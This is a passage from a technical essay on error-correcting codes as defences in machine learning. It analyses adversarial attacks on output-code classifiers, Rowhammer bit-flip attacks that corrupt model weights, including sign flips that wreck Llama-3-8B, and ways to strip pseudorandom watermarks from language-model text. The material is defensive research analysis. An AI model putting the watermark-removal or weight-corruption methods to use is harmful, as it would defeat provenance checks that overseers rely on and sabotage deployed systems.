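Any certification method can supply the individual radii. For a classifier with a straight boundary, w·x + b = 0, the radius is the distance from the image to that boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Even with this formula, rounding on a computer can make the calculated radius differ from the true one, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit the difference. For a large network, randomized smoothing can supply the radii. If each of 16 radii has a 0.1 per cent chance of being too large, the chance that at least one is too large is at most 1.6 per cent.

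A code with 16 bits and d = 8 has t = 3, so the fourth-smallest radius sets the guarantee. Suppose three classifiers are fragile, with radii 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, and the smallest radius among the other thirteen is 0.60. The decision then holds for every change smaller than 0.60, twelve times the radius of the weakest classifier, because the code can correct errors in all three fragile ones. But if one of the strong classifiers is already wrong about this image, its radius is 0, so the fourth-smallest radius is now 0.12 and the guarantee shrinks to that.

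Now suppose the 16 radii are nearly equal, running from 0.50 to 0.65 in steps of 0.01. The fourth-smallest is 0.53, only 6 per cent more than the smallest. A longer code would put the codewords further apart but add almost no distance between images. With 64 classifiers whose radii are spread evenly over the same range and a distance of 32 between codewords, the radius that matters is the sixteenth-smallest, which is still only about 0.54.

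The certificate is conservative because it allows for one change flipping all the fragile classifiers at once. If flipping them requires changes in different directions, the system would withstand more than R, but the attacks above give little reason to expect this when the classifiers share layers.

For the code's guarantee to hold, the decoder also has to round each answer to 0 or 1 before comparing codewords. Many of these systems instead weigh each answer by its confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose two codewords differ in eight places. One classifier gives a wrong answer with full confidence and contributes −1, while the other seven give right answers with low confidence and contribute 0.1 each. The total is −0.3, so the wrong codeword scores higher than the right one even though only one of the eight answers is wrong.

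If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are a distance D apart and the system classifies both correctly, no code can make their certified radii add up to more than D. Otherwise, some image between the two would have to be classified as both a cat and a dog. A designer can spread the codewords as far apart as the code's length permits, but this does not change the distance between the photographs.

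### Replies that rest on measurements

*Error-Correcting Neural Network* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019) addresses the problem of similar columns. They note that two columns can differ in every position and still set the same task, if one is the other with its labels swapped. They search for codes in which both the codewords and the tasks are far apart, then train all the classifiers together with an extra loss term meant to keep them diverse.

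With 30 classifiers, they report 71.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to 0.04, and 88.4 per cent on handwritten digits at 0.3. I would not put much weight on the first number, because the same attack left Verma and Swami's design with 63.1 per cent accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues had already brought that design below 5 per cent using smaller changes. The attack was evidently too weak to show much about either design. The classifiers also still shared most of their layers.

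The evidence is better for Philippon and Gagné's completely separate networks. Under the same attacks, the coded networks had 26.4 per cent accuracy, while sixteen ordinary ten-class networks voting together had almost zero. The coded networks' accuracy also fell to about zero once the attacker could change colour values by 0.08, so there was no sign of the masked gradients that had misled earlier testers.

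Training each network on adversarial examples made specifically for it raised accuracy under attack to 41.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.8 to 80.7 per cent. Examples made to fool the whole group helped less, giving 34.2 per cent under attack. An attacker needs to fool only four of the 16 networks, so many of the others learn nothing useful from such examples. Training each network separately is a way to raise every rᵢ in the formula above, although nobody proved a radius here.

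Tramèr and colleagues had left their readers an exercise: would it help to reject any image whose answers don't match a codeword exactly? Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, tested this and several intermediate settings. They trained 16 separate networks on handwritten digits, using a Reed–Muller code, a family that includes one with 16 bits and distance 8. The system corrects up to a chosen number of wrong answers and rejects everything else. Under attack by someone with full access to the networks, it performed like this:

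| Largest change per pixel | Wrong answers corrected | Correct | Rejected | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 41% | 56% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2% | 9% | 89% |

Correction gives the right label to many slightly changed images that the strict setting would reject, but when the changes are large, it mostly turns rejections into mistakes, as expected from Hamming's trade-off between detection and correction.

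The 41 per cent is the most important figure in the table. With no correction, the system misclassifies an image only if all 16 answers match another class's codeword, so at least eight must be wrong. A single altered image caused that many errors even in networks that shared no layers. A better attack might succeed more often, because rounding the answers leaves no gradient to follow and Fentham and colleagues had to attack through a substitute for the final decoding step.

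*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) lets a network learn its codewords from the data. Its most robust version classified 14.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard multi-step attack, compared with none for an ordinary network. On traffic signs it reached 13 per cent under attack, but its accuracy on unattacked images was 58 per cent, down from 92. Chou and Chen tested two standard attacks but none designed for their defence, so these figures may be too high.

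### Replies that rest on proofs

Researchers have proved theorems about output codes, mostly for random errors. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error rate that holds for every choice of codewords. If the codewords of the two most likely classes stay within a fixed distance of each other, lengthening the code cannot remove the excess errors.

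Yu, Jing and colleagues, in *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors*, consider a network whose weights have small random errors, as can happen in some kinds of hardware. They bound how far these errors can move the network's outputs. The decision almost certainly stays the same if half the distance between the output's codeword and its nearest rival exceeds that bound plus the output's original distance from its codeword. They divide all these distances by the square root of the code's length, so a longer code isn't automatically better. The proof assumes extremely wide networks and Gaussian errors, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which weights to change.

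*HiER-BLS* (2026) calculates exactly how far the outputs can move in any direction before the nearest codeword changes. This part of the argument holds for deliberate changes, but to guarantee anything about images, a defender would still have to prove a limit on how far a small change to the image can move the outputs.

*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) encodes the input instead, so the code's distance applies to what the attacker changes. The paper studies neurons whose inputs and weights are all +1 or −1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold, or −1 otherwise. An erased input counts as 0.

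For example, a neuron might compute x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and answer +1 if the sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The inputs 1, −1, 1 give a sum of −1, so the answer is −1. If an attacker erases the third input, the sum becomes 0 and the answer changes to +1. Adding a fourth input, the product of the other three, fixes this. The product here is −1, so the sum becomes −2. Erasing the first input now makes the sum −3, and erasing any one of the others makes it −1, so the answer stays the same.

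This works for any number of inputs. Flipping one input changes the sum by 2 and reverses the sign of the product of all the inputs, so neighbouring sums have products of opposite sign. We can place the threshold halfway between two neighbouring sums, 1 away from each. The neuron can then add the product, with a suitable fixed sign, to move both sums 1 further from the threshold. Every other sum starts at least 3 away and moves at most 1 closer. All sums are then at least 2 away, and an erasure moves them by only 1.

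A flipped input moves the sum by 2, which can be enough to change the answer, so the guarantee covers one erasure but no flips. It holds whichever input the attacker erases. The same extra bit works for every neuron that reads those inputs, whereas copying each input would double the number of inputs. Raviv and colleagues also prove that some redundancy is unavoidable, because any neuron that doesn't always give the same answer has two sets of inputs that differ in a single bit and get different answers.

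The extra bit has to be added before the attack. Raviv and colleagues imagine road signs with redundant markings that a car can still read if someone covers part of the sign with a sticker. A highway authority could add such markings to its own signs, but the proof would cover only a sticker that erased a single binary input. Nobody can add markings in advance to a pedestrian or a dog. Inside a network, the designer has more control. One parity gate per layer, computing the product of that layer's outputs, protects each neuron in the next layer against the loss of any one incoming connection.

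## Bit flips in the memory that holds model weights

Error-correcting codes suit a trained network's weights much better than photographs or road signs, because the developer writes the weights once, before an attacker can reach them, and wants exactly the same numbers back. The guarantee also assumes a limit on how many bits of one codeword an attacker can flip, and that limit is difficult to justify.

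The best-known way to flip bits in memory is Rowhammer. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, and some of the bits stored there flip. Those bits may belong to another program or, on a shared server, to another customer.

### Why one bit can be enough

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack of this kind on the memory of graphics processors. It cut a neural network's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit.

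The damage depends on which bit flips. Many networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five of the bits hold an exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which can dominate everything the network computes afterwards. The changes are less extreme in networks that store weights as 8-bit integers. Flipping the lowest bit changes such a weight by 1, while flipping the top bit, which gives the sign, changes it by 128, so a weight of 5 becomes −123.

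A few bit flips can ruin a large model. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, flipped ten well-chosen sign bits in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 71 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### A budget of one flip per word

Servers have long used SECDED memory, which corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Rowhammer attacks flipped more bits in a word than SECDED is guaranteed to detect on servers with DDR3 memory in 2019 (ECCploit) and DDR4 memory in 2025 (ECC.fail).

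Graphics processors seemed safer. After GPUHammer, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia was urging customers to switch on error correction, which is optional on many of its workstation cards. It takes 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow AI models by up to 10 per cent. The advice was sound against the attack as it then stood, because GPUHammer had found about two flips per bank. A bank is a section of the memory chip, and on the card GPUHammer attacked, Nvidia's A6000, each one holds about 8.4 million 16-byte words. If two flips land at random in a bank, the chance that they hit the same word is about 1 in 8.4 million.

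A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the number of flips on the same type of card to about 14,300 per bank. This matters so much because the number of pairs of flips grows with the square of the number of flips. If F flips land at random among W words, the expected number of words with two flips is about

F² / (2W),

which gives 12 words per bank. The team counted 26, 15, 7 and 5 in the four banks they tested, or 13 on average. So chance alone accounts for most of these double flips, and nobody had to aim two flips at one word. Seven thousand times as many flips had produced a hundred million times as many expected pairs.

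Across four types of card, with four banks tested on each, the team found 387 words with two flipped bits and two words with three. Error correction was off during these tests, and the team worked out afterwards which words would have defeated it. Three of the four types were rented cards whose provider did not let customers switch error correction on. Press reports such as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly describe the results as failures on cards with error correction switched on.

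With error correction on, the team tested only the A6000. In four banks they got 94 detected errors and one silent miscorrection, in which three flips looked like a single one and the decoder flipped a fourth bit. This is consistent with the theorem, since SECDED's guarantee doesn't cover three flips in a word. The theorem still held in 2026, as it had in 1950, but the assumption that no word would have more than two flips had become false.

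A stronger code, able to correct two flips per word, would have corrected all but two of those 389 words. But the number of words with three flips grows with the cube of the total number of flips, so an attack with ten times as many flips would produce a thousand times as many of these words. Lin and colleagues recommend combining stronger codes with hardware that prevents the flips, but warn that the codes would take more memory and bandwidth.

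### Detected too late

Two flips can do more than cause downtime. The code detects them and the card then stops, but Lin and colleagues found that programs already running on the card could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. By then, the decoder had often corrupted the data further. The 94 detected errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits each, about five on average.

From an ordinary user's program, the team took full control of the host computer, once using the silent miscorrection and once using detected errors. Detecting an error helps only if the machine stops before anyone uses the data. The attack using detected errors worked only on hosts where a protection called the IOMMU was off, as is common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

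Stopping promptly at a detected error still causes downtime. Each one killed every program on the card, and the attack caused about one error per hour of operation. If a cloud provider takes 18 minutes to restart a machine, the machine is down for about five and a half hours a day.

Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code, so a defender cannot calculate the code's minimum distance. Lin and colleagues infer from their measurements that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes of data, but no code of that size can detect every double flip. If a code has distance 4, deleting one bit from every codeword leaves a distance of at least 3, so no string is within one flip of two shortened codewords. Counting strings then shows that a codeword with r check bits can have at most 2ʳ⁻¹ bits, which is 128 when r is 8. The inferred layout has 136 bits, so either the real layout is different or some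 double flips go undetected.

### Memory that showed no flips

The same attack produced no flips on several other cards:

- the A30, which uses HBM2 memory
- the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X
- a range of other cards with GDDR6, including the A10, the L4, the L40 and the newer "Ada" generation of workstation cards

The Next Web reports that Nvidia also saw no bit flips on HBM2e. The article also lists GDDR7, but the researchers' table of tested cards does not include it.

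This is useful to anyone choosing a card today, but it only shows what one attack achieved. Lin and colleagues say these cards may be immune or may need a more sophisticated attack. In July 2025, no successful attack had been reported on the A6000 with error correction either.

An administrator can also watch the count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack in progress. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it counts a miscorrected triple flip as a successful correction.

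### Codes fitted to the weights

Ordinary memory codes protect every bit equally, although a flip in the lowest bit of a weight hardly matters. Several research groups have instead designed codes for the weights themselves, as DeepNcode does. Some of these schemes hide the check bits inside the weights, so that the model takes up no extra memory. Rahaman and colleagues compare five of them with their own scheme, SANAI, using bursts of errors that flip 6 per cent of the bits:

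| Scheme | Share of original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 1% |
| Opportunistic parity | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 94% |
| SANAI | 97% |

The comparison is rough because the figures for the first five come from an earlier paper that used less accurate versions of the networks. All the rows measure resistance to one pattern of errors, and none is a guarantee.

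SANAI first finds the layers where bit flips do the most harm. The version for language models takes the top four bits of 12 weights from those layers and treats the 48 bits as a message. It computes check bits for the message using a BCH code that corrects up to 12 errors, then hides them in the low-order bits of what Rahaman and colleagues call carriers, which are weights in less sensitive layers. In the simplest case, a check bit scrambled with a secret key replaces the lowest bit of a carrier weight. Earlier schemes kept the check bits next to the weights they protected, so one burst of errors could damage both.

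### Flipping every sign bit

The strongest guarantee in *SANAI* places no limit on the total number of flips. Suppose an attacker flips any set of sign bits in the protected layers, even all of them. Each weight has one sign bit and belongs to one codeword, and each codeword covers 12 weights. So

wrong bits in any codeword ≤ 12 ≤ t,

and the decoder restores every weight exactly. The proof needs no secret key. The budget comes from the layout of the codewords, so an attacker who finds a way to flip a million more sign bits still cannot put 13 of them in the same codeword.

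The guarantee also requires the check bits to stay intact. An attacker who flips only sign bits does not change them, at least when they are stored in the lowest bits of the carriers. Each codeword must also contain no more than 12 weights. Other versions of SANAI put 16 or 24 weights in a codeword, so sign flips alone can produce more errors than the code can handle.

Rahaman and colleagues flipped 1,174,405 sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered its exam score to 23.6 per cent. The decoder restored every weight, and the score returned to 71 per cent. Given the proof, this experiment is mainly a check that the program works as designed.

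The published attacks on language models that inspired this design flip only sign bits, but a future attacker could flip other bits too. Flipping 12 sign bits and one second-highest bit makes 13 errors, one more than SANAI corrects. When Rahaman and colleagues placed 13 errors in each of 50 codewords of the small model Qwen2-0.5B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 17.65 to 37,635.

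### Checking the code's parameters

The published parameters of this code are inconsistent. Rahaman and colleagues say that each codeword has 48 data bits and 88 check bits, for a total of 136, and that they shortened the code from a BCH code of length 127 with 50 data bits. Shortening a code means fixing some data bits at zero and leaving them out, so it can't produce codewords longer than the original 127 bits.

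A BCH code of length 127 treats the bits of a codeword as the coefficients of a polynomial, which must be zero at certain powers of a fixed element α in the finite field with 128 elements. If the polynomial is zero at α, α², and so on through α^(δ−1), then the code's minimum distance is at least δ, which is called the designed distance.

The exponents come in groups, because a polynomial with binary coefficients that is zero at some power of α is also zero at the square of that power. Doubling an exponent repeatedly, and subtracting 127 whenever the result exceeds 126, gives a group of seven, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each group requires seven check bits.

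To correct 12 errors, a code needs a distance of 25, and therefore zeros at exponents 1 to 24. Eleven groups cover these exponents, starting at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 19, 21 and 23. They require 77 check bits and leave 50 data bits, as Rahaman and colleagues say. But the group that starts at 19 also contains 25 (19, 38, 76, 25), and the group that starts at 13 contains 26. The zeros therefore continue to 26, which makes the designed distance 27 and lets the code correct 13 errors. Standard tables of BCH codes also give 13.

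So a codeword needs 48 + 77 = 125 bits. The figure of 88 check bits probably comes from a program that allows seven bits for each of 12 errors, or 84 bits, and rounds up to whole bytes. The same rule explains why Rahaman and colleagues store 32 check bits for a weaker code that has only 28. The discrepancy doesn't affect the proof about sign bits, which needs a code that corrects at least 12 errors.

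The true minimum distance of a BCH code may be larger than its designed distance. For example, the 23-bit code discovered by Marcel Golay has a designed distance of 5 as a BCH code, which guarantees that it can correct two errors, but its true distance is 7, so it can correct three.

### Shuffling with a secret key

In the versions with larger groups, SANAI also uses a secret key to shuffle the weights before dividing them into codewords. Attacks tend to concentrate on a few sensitive weights that lie close together, so if neighbouring weights shared a codeword, many of the flips would occur in it.

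Rahaman and colleagues prove that the fullest codeword is then unlikely to contain many flips, as long as the attacker chooses the flips without knowing the key. Their formula gives only the order of magnitude, but a simple count gives an actual number. Suppose there are M codewords, each of which can correct t errors, and the attacker flips one bit in each of F different weights. Any particular t + 1 of these flips all land in the same codeword with probability at most 1/Mᵗ. The chance that any codeword fails is therefore at most

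C(F, t + 1) / Mᵗ,

where C(F, t + 1) is the number of ways to choose t + 1 of the F flips.

If stored bits are randomly shuffled across 1,000 codewords that can each correct four errors, ten flips have at most a 1 in 4 billion chance of defeating any codeword. With 400 flips, the upper bound rises to about 8 per cent. Without the shuffle, an attacker can defeat a codeword with just five flips by placing them all in it.

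The count assumes that every flip hits a different weight. This matters because all the protected bits of a weight are in the same codeword. If an attacker can flip all four of them, the codeword has four errors, and a second such weight in the same codeword causes more errors than the code can correct. By the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, 39 such weights, or 156 flips, give an even chance that two share one of 1,000 codewords (with 24 weights in each). With one flip per weight, the attacker would need more than 700 flips for the same chance of success. A large language model has millions of codewords, which makes such coincidences much rarer.

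Five hundred flips chosen to do the most damage reduced an image classifier, ResNet-18, to 10.1 per cent accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When neighbouring weights were grouped into the same codeword, the flips overloaded 22 codewords, the worst of which had 14 flips, and accuracy stayed at 10.1 per cent. With shuffling, the same 500 flips were spread so that no codeword had more than three, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent. Shuffling eliminated overloaded codewords in five of the six combinations of network and dataset tested, but five codewords still failed in the sixth.

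All of this depends on the key staying secret. Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the code works and places 13 errors in each targeted codeword. These are the resulting perplexities for Qwen2-0.5B:

| Errors | No shuffle | Shuffle, attacker lacks the key | Shuffle, attacker has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48 | 17.65 | 50 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
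| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

In the last row, each error does more damage after shuffling if the attacker has the key. Rahaman and colleagues conclude the opposite from the row for 650 errors. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker with the key also did more damage after shuffling, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably, at every number of errors where they report both results. The shuffle protects only against people who lack the key, and the computer needs the key whenever it repairs the weights. An attacker who takes over that computer, as Lin and colleagues did, can probably read the key.

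### Weights outside the code

One network remained inaccurate after decoding even though its code met its guarantee. Rahaman and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with 10 per cent of its weights protected. After 500 flips, no codeword had more than two errors and the decoder corrected them all, but accuracy was still only 1.5 per cent, down from 76 per cent. The attack had also flipped bits in the other 90 per cent of the weights, which had no code. Accuracy was 75 per cent after 100 flips and 51 per cent after 250.

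A code that protects the wrong layers can fail against even a small attack. The ten sign flips that ruined Llama-3-8B-Instruct were all in one layer. When SANAI covered 10 or 20 per cent of the model, its ranking left that layer out, and the score stayed at 27 per cent. Coverage of 30 per cent included the layer, and the score recovered completely. Ranking layers only by the size of their weights missed the attacked layer of Qwen2-0.5B even at 40 per cent coverage.

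SANAI stores its check bits in other weights, which limits how many weights it can protect. Each carrier weight holds five hidden bits, so the 88 check bits for 12 weights fill 17.6 carriers. At most 12 of every 29.6 weights, or about 41 per cent, can therefore have a code before check bits have to go into the protected layers themselves. Rahaman and colleagues give a limit of 48 per cent for the version with 16 weights per codeword.

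SANAI was also tested against an attack that adapts to the defence. The attack searched for sign bits within the most fragile layer, which SANAI had protected, so by the proof above it could not succeed. A more informative test would let the attacker search the layers that no code protects.

### Check bits that must stay clean

Most of the tests with random errors damaged only the protected layers, not the carriers. In those tests, ResNet-18 kept 93.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 12 per cent of the bits in the protected layers flipped, compared with 95.1 per cent when undamaged. Only the 48 data bits of each codeword could flip, so an average codeword had about six errors, well within the limit.

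If the carriers stay free of errors, though, a second copy of the data would be better than this code. The copy would take 48 bits instead of the code's 88 check bits, and it could correct any number of flips in all four planes. A code is worth the space when the check bits can also be damaged, because a reader with two conflicting copies can't tell which is right.

Rahaman and colleagues did test carriers with errors at the same rate. At 12 per cent, they report 89.3 per cent accuracy when the check bits are also shuffled, and they attribute this to the shuffle keeping each codeword within its correction limit. That cannot be right, because a 125-bit codeword has 15 errors on average at that rate, which is more than the code can correct, and shuffling does not change the average. About three in four codewords should be beyond repair. Something else must explain the accuracy; perhaps this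 network tolerates more damage than expected. At 6 per cent, the average is between seven and eight errors, so the code should repair nearly all codewords.

### What happens to overloaded codewords

A decoder miscorrects an overloaded codeword whenever the damaged string lies within t flips of a different codeword. For strings damaged heavily and at random, the chance of this is roughly the share of all strings that lie within t flips of any codeword:

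| Code | Errors corrected | Strings within reach of a codeword | Measured miscorrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming (7,4) | 1 | 100% | 100% with two errors (by exhaustive count) |
| BCH, 126 bits, 14 of them check bits | 2 | 49% | 47% with three or four errors |
| BCH, 127 bits, 28 of them check bits | 4 | 4% | 3% with five errors |
| BCH, 125 bits, 77 of them check bits | 12 | about 1 in 8 million | not reported |

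The middle two rows come from circuits and programs that Rahaman and colleagues built to check weights on their way from memory to the processor. They tried two error-correcting designs, one of them a version of the 14-bit circuit, and these miscorrected 44 to 47 per cent of overloaded blocks. A correcting circuit would also have needed a buffer as large as the whole set of weights. They therefore chose a circuit that only detects errors and leaves the repair to software. The same code has a distance of 5, so when it is used only for detection, it detects every pattern of up to four flips in a block.

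The long code in the last row would almost never miscorrect random damage, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. If another codeword differs from the stored one in 27 bits, an attacker who can reach both data bits and check bits can flip 15 of them. A decoder that corrects 12 errors then flips the other 12, which produces the wrong codeword, and reports a successful repair. This attack takes only two more flips than exceeding the decoder's 12-error limit.

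## Watermarks that survive a bounded number of edits

A developer who watermarks a model's output only needs to be able to tell later whether a given text or image came from that model, whereas one who encodes the model's weights wants to recover every bit. The watermark is a hidden pattern that a detector can find with a secret key, and it should survive some editing. Error-correcting codes provide that resilience, but an ordinary code has too much visible structure. In the (7,4) code, for example, the third, fifth and seventh bits always determine the first. If a model's word choices followed such a rule, anyone who collected enough of its output could notice it, and the writing might suffer.

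### Codewords that look random

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) devised codes whose codewords no efficient algorithm can tell from random strings without the key, however many it sees. With the key, a decoder recognises a codeword even after a limited number of errors. It almost never accepts a string written independently of the key, a property called soundness. A basic watermark conveys only that the content is marked, so the decoder just accepts or rejects.

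Their main construction uses parity checks like Hamming's but keeps them secret. Each check covers t positions chosen at random. The encoder picks a random string that passes every check and then deliberately flips a small share of its bits. The detector counts how many checks a string passes. An unrelated string passes about half of them. If a fraction e of a codeword's bits have flipped at random, each check passes with probability

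½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ.

Suppose a codeword has 16,384 bits, the key has 16,000 checks, and a fifth of the bits are wrong. If each check covers three positions, 60.8 per cent of the checks pass. That is about 1,730 more than half, whereas the count for an unrelated string typically differs from half by about 63. With 14 positions per check, only about six more than half pass, which is too few to detect.

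Small checks therefore tolerate more errors, but they are easier to find. There are only about 730 billion ways to choose three positions out of 16,384, and a computer can try them all. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length, so the search is slow for long codewords and the checks still tolerate a fixed share of errors.

The deliberate flips also help hide the code, which anyone with enough undamaged codewords could expose using ordinary algebra. They let the proof rely on the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of telling slightly damaged codewords of a random linear code from random strings. Christ and Gunn assume either that LPN resists attacks taking roughly 2^√n steps, or that ordinary LPN is hard and nobody can efficiently detect small checks hidden in an otherwise random code. In the first version of their paper, the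 second assumption was false for the parameters they chose. They changed the parameters after an anonymous reviewer spotted the error.

### Putting a codeword into text

Suppose, for simplicity, that a language model writes in bits. (A real model writes tokens, but a program can assign bits to them.) At each step the model computes the probability p that the next bit is 1, and the program normally draws a random number to decide. A watermarking program uses the next bit of a codeword, x, as part of that random choice:

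- If p is at most ½, it writes 0 when x is 0, and when x is 1 it writes 1 with probability 2p.
- If p is above ½, it writes 1 when x is 1, and when x is 0 it writes 1 with probability 2p − 1.

If x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the next bit is still 1 with probability p. Since codewords look random, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the marked text from ordinary output. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword.

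The more predictable the model's next bit is, the more often the text differs from the codeword. The probability of a mismatch at a given bit is |p − ½|. When p is 0.5, the bit always matches the codeword. When p is 0.9, it differs 40 per cent of the time, and when p is 1, it differs half the time and so reveals nothing about x. These mismatches use up part of the error budget before anyone edits the text, just as honest disagreement among models did in the vote on poisoned data.

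If mismatches affect a fraction m of the bits and later edits independently flip a fraction a, the total error rate e satisfies

1 − 2e = (1 − 2m)(1 − 2a).

With m = 0.4 and a = 0.1, the total error rate is 0.42, which a long enough code can still tolerate. But an attacker who chooses where to edit can do more damage with the same number of changes. Suppose a text has 1,000 bits, of which 800 were forced and 200 were free choices between equally likely options. The forced bits disagree with the codeword about 400 times. An attacker who can run the same model can identify the 200 free bits and replace each with a random one. This changes about 100 bits, a tenth of the text, and brings the total to about 500 errors. A random string would have as many, so the watermark is completely gone.

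Entropy measures this freedom of choice. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a forced choice has none. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, note that earlier robust schemes need more entropy per token as the vocabulary grows. Their own scheme needs one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens, regardless of vocabulary size. It provably survives substitutions in just under half the tokens if the substitutions fall at random.

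Real text may still have too little entropy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, put Christ and Gunn's watermark into a DeepSeek language model. They believe this was the watermark's first real implementation. At settings that produced reasonable text, the original decoder could not detect the watermark even without an attack. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees detection only for text with enough entropy.

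### What the attacker is allowed to see

The proof about minimum distance holds however much the attacker knows. A detector that counts secret checks is more fragile, because someone who knows the checks can choose errors that fool it. Later work has therefore extended the guarantee to better-informed attackers. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, consider an attacker who collects many marked outputs. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, give the attacker the detection key itself. The table shows what share of a codeword's bits may be wrong, including the mismatches left by the embedding:

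| What the attacker has | Construction | Errors tolerated | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: errors fall at random | Christ and Gunn | under 1/2, plus random deletions | LPN; varied text for deletions |
| One marked output | Christ and Gunn | under 1/2 | LPN |
| Many outputs, or the key for making codewords | Alrabiah and colleagues | under 1/2 to detect a mark, under 1/4 to read a message | LPN |
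| Many outputs and the detector's answers | Alrabiah and colleagues | under 1/4 | LPN |
| The detection key and unlimited computing time | Christ and colleagues | nearly as many as the underlying code corrects | permuted codes conjecture |

An attacker with one output may study it and change any bits, but the errors must not depend on the key. Long texts can easily violate this condition by accident. They contain several codewords, and the model's later blocks depend on earlier ones, so the mismatches between the text and the codewords can depend on the key. Christ and Gunn initially overlooked this, so their robustness claim was incorrect. They fixed the problem by combining each codeword with a random string before embedding it.

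Alrabiah and colleagues use a contrived model to show why it matters whether an attacker sees many outputs. The model watermarks its answers unless the prompt itself contains a watermark. This doesn't help an attacker who has only one output, but one who can query the model twice can paste the first answer in as the second prompt and get unwatermarked text without editing a word.

A slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code provably withstands attackers who have many outputs. To the attacker, the secret checks are a random sample from the enormous set of all small checks consistent with what the attacker knows. If errors affect fewer than half the bits, by a fixed margin, noticeably more than half of the checks in that set are still satisfied. The same is then almost certainly true of the secret sample.

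The one-quarter limit for messages is another case of Hamming's condition. Two codewords that look random differ in about half their positions. A string midway between a codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1 therefore differs from each in about a quarter of the positions, and no decoder can return both messages. A detector that only accepts or rejects doesn't have to tell two messages apart, so it can tolerate changes to up to half the positions.

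An attacker who can query the detector may learn about the key by seeing which damaged codewords it still accepts. To prevent this, Alrabiah and colleagues embed in each codeword the information needed to rebuild it. The decoder rebuilds the original, counts the differences and rejects the input if there are more than a fixed number. The attacker then learns only what they could have worked out by counting the differences themselves.

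An attacker who knows the secret checks can fool all these detectors by changing a vanishing share of the bits. Christ and colleagues warn that motivated attackers can often learn the detection key at practical settings. Their own construction takes an ordinary error-correcting code, shuffles its positions, relabels the symbols at each position, and adds random errors. The decoder uses the key to undo the shuffling and relabeling, then corrects errors as usual, so an attacker with the key faces the same correction limit as one without it.

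Only this last guarantee matches the worst case in classical coding theory, where the attacker knows everything about the decoder and has unlimited time. There is a negligible chance that the random errors added during encoding use up the whole budget and cause a failure, but the attacker cannot influence that.

The scheme relies on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, that the scrambled codewords look random. Christ and colleagues show that it follows from an older conjecture, which cryptographers had used for private database searches. They also prove that a small number of scrambled codewords over a small alphabet are almost perfectly random. Leaving out the shuffle, the relabelling or the random errors makes the conjecture false for some codes. If the conjecture fails for the code in use, the mark may become visible, but it will be no easier to remove within the allowed number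 of edits.

The theorems also give little guidance on how long a codeword must be in practice. Wang and colleagues calculate that Christ and Gunn's construction needs codewords longer than 2²⁴ bits (about 17 million) for 128-bit security, the usual standard, which means the best attack takes around 2¹²⁸ steps. They estimate that the longest output of leading language models in 2025 is 2¹⁵ tokens. One image watermark of this type has room for 2¹⁴ bits.

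### The limit at half the bits

No cleverer code can raise the limit of one half for detection. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that if the alphabet has q symbols, no watermark can reliably survive changes to more than a fraction

1 − 1/q

of them. For bits this is one half, and for an alphabet of four symbols it is three quarters.

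The attack in the proof replaces every symbol with a random one, which produces a uniformly random string independent of the watermark. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. Robustness requires the detector to accept the new string because it came from a marked text, but soundness requires the detector to reject it because it is indistinguishable from a string that never had a mark.

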